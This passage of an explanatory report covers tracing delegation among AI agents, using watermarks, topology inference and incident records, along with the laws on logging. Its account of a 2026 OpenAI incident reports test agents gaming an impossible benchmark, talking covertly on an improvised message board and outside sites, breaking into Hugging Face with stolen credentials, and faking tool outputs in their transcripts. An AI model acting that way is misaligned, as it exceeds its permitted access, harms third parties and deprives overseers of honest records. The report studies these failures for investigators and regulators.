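The average margin is 0.4, so the cumulative sum starts at 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. It is furthest from zero at window 3, so the software puts a boundary there. B has the highest score before that point, and C has it in most windows from there on. The software therefore finds a passage by B followed by a passage by C, and draws an arrow from B to C in a transition graph.

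### Accuracy when names and boundaries are missing

Nian and colleagues first tested the method on a dataset of multi-agent dialogues. Teams of four, five or six agents worked in a chain, a star or a tree, giving nine combinations with 484 samples each. All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and the window was 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words.

The table compares the results with three alternatives. KGW is an earlier watermark, used here with a separate key for each agent. The statistical model uses no watermark and compares each passage with a prototype of each agent's text. In the last column, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek read the text and assigned it to agents. Segment overlap is the share of an agent's true and inferred text that appears in both. Transition similarity measures how closely the inferred arrows match the true order of speakers.

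| Measure | Implicit Execution Tracing | KGW | Statistical model | Language models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tokens with the right agent | 0.82–0.87 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.19–0.32 |
| Segment overlap | 0.81–0.84 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.11–0.19 |
| Transition similarity | 0.91–0.95 | 0.40–0.62 | 0.78–0.83 | Not measured |

With four agents, random guessing would get a quarter of the tokens right, so the language models did little better than chance. The statistical model did surprisingly well without any marks. Implicit Execution Tracing beat it by only 5 to 12 percentage points in token accuracy, but by 18 to 26 points in segment overlap.

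The second test used Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent jobs in which annotators have identified the agent responsible and the decisive mistake. Nian and colleagues damaged the transcripts in two ways. They replaced every agent's name with the same generic label, or they kept the names but joined all the messages and cut the text again at random points. A language model then tried to name the responsible agent, using three ways of searching the transcript. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

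| Search | Marks | Intact transcript | Names removed | Boundaries scrambled |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole transcript at once | No | 54.3 | 4.2 | 24.5 |
| Whole transcript at once | Yes | 54.2 | 24.5 | 36.7 |
| Step by step | No | 35.2 | 0.0 | 33.5 |
| Step by step | Yes | 33.1 | 21.5 | 37.0 |
| Repeated halving | No | 44.1 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Repeated halving | Yes | 42.7 | 22.0 | 35.3 |

The near-zero scores without marks are unsurprising, since those transcripts contained no names for the model to choose from. With marks, the model was roughly half as accurate as it was on intact transcripts. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because the step-by-step search did better on scrambled transcripts than on intact ones. Most of the remaining errors occur because assigning blame is difficult, and the model often got it wrong even with every name in place.

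The marks did not significantly change how well the agents solved arithmetic and school mathematics problems. Nian and colleagues used 100 problems of each kind, so a small loss of quality could have gone unnoticed.

### The order of passages

A transition graph shows the order of passages in the final text, and Nian and colleagues are explicit that this need not match the communication between agents. Suppose the buyer's report opens with an introduction by A1, continues with B's table and a certificate translated by C, and closes with a conclusion by A1. The two graphs would be:

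```
Order of passages:   A1 -> B,  B -> C,  C -> A1
Actual handoffs:     A -> A1,  A -> B,  B -> C
```

Only the arrow from B to C appears in both graphs. A made two of the three handoffs but is missing from the first graph because it wrote none of the report.

Even this example assumes that A1 copied the others' text unchanged. The tests joined the agents' outputs end to end, but A1 had to write a new report from B's material. If A1 rewrote everything, the report would carry only A1's marks, and the reconstruction would omit B and C. The leaked file would carry no marks, because the buyer's firm wrote it before any agent saw it.

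Moderate editing does less damage. In a four-agent chain, cutting a quarter of the text reduced token accuracy by 0.6%. Translating the text into French and back reduced it by 2.4%, and into Chinese and back by 5.3%. But Nian and colleagues supplied the correct segment boundaries in these tests, so they did not measure whether the software could still find the boundaries after such editing.

Some of B's text, such as a table of supplier names, prices and dates, would also be hard to mark. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* that watermarks of this kind are often much weaker in short texts and in texts that leave the model little choice of words.

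### Cooperation and the registry of keys

Every operator has to install the marking software before the job starts. Installing it requires control over how the model picks tokens, which company 3 may not have if it rents C's model from a vendor. The auditor also needs a registry that links each agent to its key and tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If A finds B during the job, B must already be in the registry or join it before writing anything.

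Adding eight unused keys to the registry in a test with four or six agents lowered token accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. A missing key is more serious because the formulas always pick the registered agent with the highest score. A passage by E, the unrecorded agent at a fifth company, would therefore be attributed to another agent. A minimum score could let the software label such passages "unknown", but some passages by registered agents would then be labelled "unknown" too.

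Nian and colleagues assume honest agents and do not address forgery. The same key creates and detects the marks, so anyone who copied the registry could write text in B's name. A forger may not even need the key. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, describe "piggyback spoofing", in which somebody changes only a crucial detail in marked text. If the watermark survives the edit, a detector will still attribute the altered sentence to the original author. For example, changing "certificate expired" to "certificate valid" in C's translation would make C appear responsible for the false statement. Feng and colleagues add a second, fragile mark that breaks when somebody edits the text, so a detector can tell whether the text has been altered.

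Marks in text also reveal little about what an agent did with its tools. *TRACE* (2026) explains that software converts an agent's decision into a structured record, such as a tool's name and settings, and that most of the tokens carrying the mark are lost in the conversion. Some researchers therefore hide the mark in the agent's choice of actions. Earlier versions failed when somebody renamed a tool. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) groups actions by meaning instead, which raised detection after rewriting from 0.05–0.17 to 0.49–0.66 across five models. *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) calls it an open question whether such marks are reliable when an agent's working conditions keep changing. These methods also need a surviving record of the actions, so they could not replace company 3's deleted log.

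### What outsiders have recovered from test systems

Without marks or logs, an investigator could try to infer from the agents' outputs which agents exchanged information. Most research on this comes from security and assumes an attacker who wants to copy a system's design or find its weak points. Operators often treat that design as confidential intellectual property, and researchers are developing ways to hide it, including He, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection*.

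The studies measure accuracy with the F1 score, which for links is:

```
F1 = 2 × correct links / (real links + inferred links)
```

If a system has ten links and an observer infers ten, nine of them correctly, the score is 0.9.

Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, assumed an observer who could only send requests through the public interface and read the final output. They tested five fixed arrangements of agents in three software frameworks, using GPT-4o throughout. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CIA*, assumed the same access and tested systems with an average of three to seven agents.

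In *Web Weaver*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) assumed a much stronger observer, who controlled one agent inside the system, knew which agents took part, and had labelled dialogues from another system to learn from. In the active version, the observer could also induce the other agents to disclose more than they normally would.

| Study | Access | F1 for links |
|---|---|---:|
| Liang and colleagues | Public interface and final output | 0.94 on average |
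| Wu and colleagues | Public interface and final output | 0.66–0.86 |
| Xiong and colleagues, active version | One agent inside, with further disclosures from others | 0.87–1.00 |
| Xiong and colleagues, passive version | One agent inside | 0.79–0.82 |

Liang and colleagues also identified the agents themselves with an average F1 of 0.94. Chains were the easiest to recover, and stars and trees were harder. The active version of Xiong and colleagues' method still scored highly with 20 agents.

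High scores are less impressive when nearly every possible link exists. In one of Wu and colleagues' settings, systems of five agents solved school mathematics problems. Five agents can have at most ten links if information flows only from earlier agents to later ones, and these systems averaged 8.19. Guessing that each agent passed its output to every later agent would score about 0.90, while Wu and colleagues' method scored 0.77. Both the guess and the method require knowing the order in which the agents worked. In the supplier job, only three of the six possible links among the four agents exist, so the same guess would score 0.67 and include three handoffs that didn't happen.

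The study also shows that similar text is weak evidence of contact, because agents that use the same model and work on the same task tend to write alike whether or not they communicate. Wu and colleagues measured how often their method ranked a real link above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. Correcting for shared style and subject matter raised the result from 0.51–0.63 to 0.76–0.99.

### From fixed systems to temporary structures

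An observer can question a fixed system many times because its links stay the same between requests, but the supplier structure existed for a single job. If the investigator sent A a similar request a week later, B might choose a different translator, and even a perfect inference would describe the new job. Only outputs saved from the original job can be evidence about it.

The test systems also had a known, complete list of members, which the investigator in the supplier case does not have. A method that sorts text among A1, B and C cannot detect E.

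Recognising a model's style will not fill this gap reliably. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that identification accuracy drops sharply when a model has rewritten a text or combined several sources, which is most of what A1 and B do. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) adds that a working system must handle subjects and future model versions that were not available during its training. Even a correct answer would identify only the model, not the company.

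Inference across four companies could be easier than in most of these tests, because the agents may run on different models and write less alike. But companies can also limit what their agents disclose, and each agent may rewrite what it receives, which could make inference harder. No study here has measured the net effect. Xiong and colleagues did not test live collaborations, partly because of consent and privacy concerns. The published scores therefore probably overstate how well inference would work on a temporary structure that crosses company boundaries.

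### Inferred links as evidence

Small errors compound across links. If each link is inferred correctly 94% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of recovering all ten links of a job is about 54%. Errors may instead cluster around one agent, which would change the figure and make that agent's role especially uncertain.

An inferred link may also be a decoy. In *Illusion*, Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) added false links to test systems, along with messages that looked like ordinary work but had little effect on the answer. The F1 score of the strongest inference method fell from over 0.87 to 0.62. Filtering out suspicious messages beforehand made the result worse, because the filters also removed genuine ones. The decoy messages do pass between agents, so recovering a message does not prove that its sender contributed to the work. Cheung and colleagues have not yet tested the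 decoys on structures that change during a job.

The more widely an investigator searches, the more false matches turn up. Phan and colleagues consider a million documents, of which one in a thousand carries a watermark. A detector that finds 90% of the marked documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce about 900 correct matches and 999 false ones. Searching the web for text by C would raise the same problem, even with a detector that seemed excellent in laboratory tests. Phan and colleagues point out that attributing a document in a legal dispute requires stronger evidence than flagging it for internal review.

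A keyed mark generally deserves more weight than a resemblance in style, especially when the passage is long and a registry existed before the dispute. The other side still has to be able to check the result, and if only company 2 holds B's key, everyone else has to trust company 2's detector. Phan and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let company 2 prove it ran the detector correctly without revealing the key.

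Neither marks nor inferred links show who authorised a handoff. The passive version of Xiong and colleagues' method does not give a link's direction, so it could connect B and C without showing which delegated to the other. A missing link also does not rule out an agent's involvement, since the agent may have contributed without leaving recognisable text.

An inferred link is most useful for deciding whom to ask next. If the report contains a passage that resembles C's work, the investigator can ask company 3 to preserve its records and ask company 2 whether B used C. A log entry, a signed handoff or a matching file hash could then confirm the connection. If those records no longer exist, the investigator should report the link as a possibility and explain how they inferred it, including which other agents the method considered.

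## What investigators could reconstruct after the OpenAI agent incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI ran the agents and held their transcripts, so it faced few of the obstacles that the buyer's investigator faces in the supplier case. Working out which agents had communicated still took weeks.

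The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given weakness in software. Some tasks were probably impossible, and agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but these agents left notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed in the notes.

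The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a 91-page report by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

### How two companies found that they had the same incident

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but, according to ElcomSoft, did not know which model drove the agent or who operated it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to unusual activity around its package server. At first, OpenAI had no reason to connect this activity with Hugging Face.

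OpenAI's responders made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had come across the same third-party account and the name of OpenAI's package server. No trace identifier or signed handoff linked the two companies' records, so they identified the operator by comparing what each had found.

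OpenAI had seen parts of the activity much earlier. An internal team noticed messages on the board around 26 May. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. When OpenAI rebuilt the server after an outage on 4 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or recognise the significance of the messages, and nobody had connected the relevant records the company already had.

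Others could see only part of the attack. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from its own logs and from agent logs on an outside machine. The article's own analysis used 510 files that the agents left in two public repositories. The files allowed a partial reconstruction down to individual commands, but they were uploaded within a span of less than nine hours, and the campaign lasted about 108 hours.

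### Matching messages to agents

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from two sets of records. One was a copy that OpenAI made of the main message board on 20 July. It contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, with most of the files split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The other was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

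Messages on the board appeared only under names the agents had chosen for themselves. To identify a writer, the investigators searched the transcripts for the action that had posted the message. They also looked for agents that had read it and acted on it. At first they could not tell whether each name belonged to one agent. They also mistook "PHASEONE" for a project stage, when it was part of the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Once they had fuller transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its writer, and they found that each name usually belonged to a single agent.

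The agents had trouble with names too. On 13 July, after one accidentally posted as another, some began to sign their messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. Investigators could match keys to agents only through the transcripts, because nobody had verified the agents' identities when they published their keys.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example by asking its computer for the date. If an agent saw the time *t1* and, *n* steps later, the time *t2*, the estimate for step *k* was:

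```
t1 + (k / n) × (t2 − t1)
```

If an agent saw the time 14:00 and, ten steps later, 14:20, the method would assign 14:08 to its fourth step. The method treats every step as equally long, so one slow step can distort the result.

The investigators tested their method of estimating times by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where times were easier to estimate. The method could show how the attack developed from hour to hour, but it could not reliably order actions that different agents took a few seconds apart.

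### Measuring what was missing

The investigators visited OpenAI three times, and their picture of the incident changed as the company gave them more transcripts.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of relevant agent activity |
|---|---:|---:|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later 285 | Not yet measured |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% |

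The investigators obtained these estimates by sampling messages from the board and searching the transcripts for their writers. On the second visit, a random sample of 100 included 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those 15. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them, which suggested a true share of roughly 30% after allowing for missed matches.

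OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit it used a simpler rule and supplied the period's ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the board's location. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the likely writer of six more. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because a true share of about 95% could also produce one miss in 100. The share in the table is lower because parts of many transcripts were missing.

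This check requires a second record of the same events, so it doesn't cover messages sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the package server during the period, but agents also exchanged files through outside services.

Agents could also have altered the records, because they had gained administrator access to the package server before OpenAI copied the board. Wijk and colleagues saw only failed attempts to delete or edit messages, but could not rule out that others had succeeded.

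The outside investigators found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to return "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. But OpenAI reported that no observed attempt of this kind affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The investigators' account is more convincing because it includes concrete examples, unless OpenAI's monitors used a different log from the one it gave the investigators.

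### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. These agents often started large trees of sub-agents.

The investigators ran twelve searches across the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as tampering with transcripts or deceiving people. In each stretch of text, the model picked out relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of others, and wrote its conclusions. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators read selected passages themselves. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

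The AI readers made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the false tool outputs. When the investigators later searched specifically for tampering, the model still missed a case involving the agent that had founded the message board.

The readers also tended to accept the explanations of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it harmless diagnostics. The first AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because it treated approval of the change by other attacking agents on the message board as a kind of permission.

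Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express. The agents' private vocabulary also confused the AI readers. For example, the agents used "poisoned" to mean that an agent had seen its test answer in a way it expected would disqualify it.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose, though they noticed no specific lie. They expect a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help.

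The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans is less certain than a match between a message and the action that posted it. A person can check such a match, but the finding about hiding relies on AI readers recognising deception, which they sometimes failed to do.

### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the messages from May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI requested.

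The investigators could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices. They could not search the company's systems directly or question the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and allowed them to quote at most thirty passages of the agents' reasoning. They said that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions.

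The outside investigators took no payment for the assessment. They stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that, in making judgments during drafting and redaction, they had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, told the New York Times that the investigation had covered only a small part of events, and perhaps not the most important part. He thought the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was.

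OpenAI extended the visit from two days to six and supplied the larger set of transcripts after the investigators showed that the earlier set was incomplete. Without this cooperation, the investigators would have seen less than a third of the relevant activity. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the investigators didn't grasp the complex way the agents organised themselves until the last day in the offices.

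### What emerged later

OpenAI staff had already told the Black Hat security conference that the activity leading up to the breach began in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report added that agents first wrote a file to the package server on 20 April and that the first message followed on 12 May, when an agent asked others to upload a file it could not find.

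In September, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had also used a German-language wiki as a message board, and OpenAI confirmed this, according to The Indian Express (2026). A few days later, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* described the work of six independent investigators or groups. All those Reuters interviewed had found more than ten further sites, including other wikis, text-storage pages and university link shorteners. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* reports that Sydney Von Arx's group counted 23. The counts overlap, so they cannot be added together, and Reuters could not verify every site.

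Outside investigators had to rely on traces the agents left in public. They looked for identical strings of text, similar usernames and the same obscure questions, such as one about cancer in Iowa. Some activity came from internet addresses at Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. An Azure address is weak evidence by itself because other companies also use the service. An unusual string appearing on several sites at about the same time is stronger evidence. Without transcripts, the investigators could not establish how many agents had read a message or what they had done with it.

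The 95% estimate for the main board covered one server during one week in July, so the additional sites do not contradict it. Agents used those sites between May and July for a different job, answering research questions. OpenAI told Reuters that its wider review was continuing and had so far found nothing as severe or as large as the Hugging Face incident.

### The transcripts that Anthropic missed

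Anthropic, another AI developer, had a related problem with its own records. It scanned 141,000 transcripts from its evaluations and found three incidents in which its models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic used AI agents for the scan because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. According to the company's post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR.

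Better logging would not have prevented this mistake, because the record of the fourth incident existed all along. Anthropic needed a reliable list of its test runs, including which ones could reach the internet, to check whether the search had covered everything. At OpenAI, investigators could compare the transcripts with the message board. The model in Anthropic's fourth incident was working on a task of its own, so looking for messages between agents cannot find such a case.

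### Coordination without delegation

Most of what happened on the message board was coordination among peers rather than delegation. In coordination, agents with separate tasks share information or divide up work without granting authority to one another or acting on one another's behalf. OpenAI had given each agent its own test task and had not authorised any of them to work together.

A simplified example with four invented agents shows why a record of delegations would have missed this:

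```
Delegations                    Messages
OpenAI gives P a test task     P posts a question; Q reads it
OpenAI gives Q a test task     Q posts a method; P, R and S read it
OpenAI gives R a test task     R posts a password; S reads it
OpenAI gives S a test task
```

The left-hand column contains no link between any two agents. If S then uses the password, a delegation identifier would correctly show that S was working on its own test, but not that S got the password from R or the method from Q.

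The attack on Hugging Face grew after one agent posted credentials it had found and another, the next day, posted a working method for getting data out of Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents then switched to the attack. AI readers examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and attributed only 25 of those cases to a direct assignment or division of labour. These labels, which the investigators did not check closely, suggest that most agents joined without anyone assigning them the work.

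Some agents assigned tasks to others. The agent called PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and recipients often passed parts of the work on. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. PHASEONE[big] had no authority from OpenAI to pass on with these tasks.

The value of a perfect record of handoffs therefore depends on what it covered. OpenAI gives its models an official tool for starting sub-agents and exchanging messages with them, but a log of that tool would have included nothing from the board. A log that included every assignment on the board would have shown PHASEONE[big]'s role, but not how passwords and methods spread among agents that nobody had assigned to use them.

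Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages from 7 to 13 July by their opening characters. They classified about 37,400 as sharing information or ideas, 19,300 as questions or requests, and only 3,800 as coordination, which includes assignments. The coordination figure is too low because the method misses some assignments. One from PHASEONE[big], for example, begins with the code for a reply, so it would be classified as information. Even so, sharing information was clearly a large part of what the agents did.

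### Records that could show peer coordination

The most useful additional record would be a log of who wrote to and read from each shared resource. On the package server, it would have shown which agent posted a password and which agents later opened the message. But the log would need to identify individual agents. Many of OpenAI's test runs shared one login for the server until early July, and an agent could post under any name on the later board.

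A log of reads would still not prove that a message had influenced anyone. Wijk and colleagues counted a read only if the agent then did something significant with what it had read, which they had to establish from the transcript. An investigator therefore needs the log to find possible contacts and the transcript to see what the agents did with what they read.

Automatic monitoring of the agents' reasoning could have exposed the coordination while it was happening. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for. Detection alone is also not enough. After the June alert, staff correctly linked the activity to the message board but still allowed the test to continue. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR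 proposed in July that companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

Peer coordination would be harder to reconstruct across several companies than it was within OpenAI. In the supplier case, an investigator repeating the sampling test could take messages from T, the storage tool, but would need transcripts from companies 1, 2 and 3 to find out who wrote them. Each company could refuse, or could provide a selection that left out the important transcripts, as OpenAI's first selection did. Hugging Face's position on 16 July may be more typical than OpenAI's, since it had evidence of an agent's actions but did not know whose agent it was.

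In other respects the OpenAI incident was unusually hard to reconstruct, because it involved more than a thousand agents and some of them falsified their records. Ordinary jobs are far smaller, and an investigator could read the transcripts of A, A1, B and C without an AI reader. But coordination can go unnoticed in a small job too. If C and another company's agent left notes for each other in a shared folder at T, the handoff records of companies 1, 2 and 3 would show nothing unusual. An investigator could find the exchange in company 4's access log if the log recorded reads as well as writes and each agent had its own account.

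## Legal duties to record delegation and answer for it

OpenAI chose to open its transcripts to outside investigators after the attack on Hugging Face. In the supplier case, the buyer's investigator would have to ask four companies, some of which might refuse or have no records left. Lawmakers can require companies to record their handoffs, or decide who pays when nobody can reconstruct them. The EU's AI Act, California's AB 316 and Singapore's framework for AI agents each do part of this, but none currently requires any of the four companies to record a handoff.

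### The EU's logging duty

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The law firm Cooley lists these as systems used in employment, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. In the supplier case, company 1 is the provider of A and the buyer's firm is its deployer.

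The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise it in use. The article specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the level of detail depends on the system's purpose.

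Article 12 does not mention delegation or other agents. Company 1 could argue that a log of A's own inputs and outputs is enough, and a regulator could reply that nobody can identify A's risks without knowing what A sent to B. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* takes the stricter view for high-risk work that people and AI systems share. It argues, as an interpretation and not a legal ruling, that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy the article because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation or oversight.

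Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If this applied to company 3, deleting C's log after 14 days would be illegal.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for components of regulated products. Cooley explains that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. A system already on the market on the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

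Even after 2027, the supplier report would probably fall outside the logging duty, because choosing suppliers is not on the high-risk list. If the buyer had instead asked A to rank job applicants, with B collecting their references and C translating their diplomas, company 1 would have to build logging into A. It could also get access to some of company 2's records, because Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and a third party whose service goes into it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The July amendment made a breach of this rule punishable by a fine.

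The route probably ends at company 2. Company 1 cannot make an agreement with company 3 if it doesn't know that C exists, and if A found B in a registry seconds before the handoff, there may be no written agreement with company 2 either. Company 3 might also argue that translating diplomas is a "narrow procedural task", which the Act exempts from the high-risk rules. According to Cooley, a provider that relies on this exemption must still register its system in an EU database. The entry would show that C was on the market, but not that it had worked on this job.

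### Incident reports and orders to keep data

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The July amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not this article, so the reporting duty appears to apply to no systems until December 2027.

A leaked business file might not count as a serious incident under the Act. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If the delegation record is missing, company 3 may hear about the harm without realising that C was involved,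 and so may not report it.

Under a separate duty in Article 55, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces much of the Act. According to Cooley, the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Office gained its enforcement powers a year later.

Whether Article 55 covered the attack on Hugging Face is debatable. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. Most of the agents ran on a research model, but a few ran on the public GPT-5.6 Sol. Even where the duty applies, it concerns the incident as a whole, so OpenAI could describe the break-in accurately without listing which agents had exchanged messages.

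The European Union also gave the AI Office power to order a company to keep all data and documents that the Office considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act. The Office can inspect premises, copy records and fine a company that disobeys. With some exceptions, these powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Office could therefore order company 1 to keep A's logs if company 1 built A on its own model, but a national authority would normally supervise B if company 2 built it on another company's model.

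Such an order can stop a company from deleting its logs but cannot recover those already deleted. Also, the Office may use the information it collects only to enforce the Act. The buyer therefore cannot count on an EU investigation to supply evidence for a compensation claim.

### California removes one defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, limits what defendants can argue in lawsuits but does not require anyone to keep records. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether it was foreseeable. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the parties can also present evidence that somebody else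 was at fault. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition narrow.

Suppose the buyer sues company 1 in California. AB 316 bars company 1 from defending itself by arguing that A decided on its own to send B the whole folder. The law still allows company 1 to argue that C published the file, or that the buyer has not shown that the leak came from this job. Both arguments are harder to refute if company 3 has deleted its log.

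In a 2026 post on the website of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which company loses the defence when the systems of three companies interact. The simplest case is clear from the text, because company 3 uses C and so cannot blame C's autonomy. The objection is stronger for company 1. If the buyer alleges that C caused the leak, a court would have to decide whether company 1 "used" C, which another company's agent had picked.

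### Singapore's recommendations

Singapore has the most specific guidance on multi-agent systems. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's January announcement, presents the framework as guidance for organisations, so the framework creates no new legal duty. IMDA, the country's regulator for media and digital technology, issued the current version in May. That version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), adds a section on multi-agent risks.

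The EU's July amendment includes "Agentic AI" as an example of "other emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems. It attaches no rule about recording delegation to this entry.

IMDA recommends that every agent have a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The organisation should record in what capacity the agent acts, for example on its own or for a named user, and what authority the user delegates to it. Permissions should normally be non-transferable. Read strictly, this means A could not pass the buyer's permissions to B, and B would need a new grant.

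IMDA also recommends tracing each step of a job, including interactions between agents, and keeping failure logs that nobody can delete. If the buyer's firm had followed the guidance, it would have asked company 1 for records of A's tool calls and access history. If a supplier cannot provide such features, IMDA suggests choosing another product or limiting the agent's access to sensitive data. The buyer's firm might then have kept the confidential file out of A's folder.

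IMDA says that organisations deploying agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. This also applies to the buyer's firm, which would be accountable to a supplier for using A if the leaked file contained that supplier's trade secrets.

IMDA's guidance is less detailed for agents outside the company. Its example of dividing accountability is a three-agent report-drafting system at PwC Singapore, where one organisation assigns every role. For outside agents, IMDA relies mainly on contracts and on asking suppliers for transparency. It acknowledges that problems are harder to anticipate once agents cross organisational boundaries.

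The table applies the three regimes to each party. Its EU column assumes the job-applicant version of the case because the column would be empty for the original supplier report.

| Party | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | AB 316, in a California lawsuit | Singapore's framework, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's firm | Keep the logs of A that it controls | Cannot blame A's autonomy | Answer for its use of A; ask company 1 for logs |
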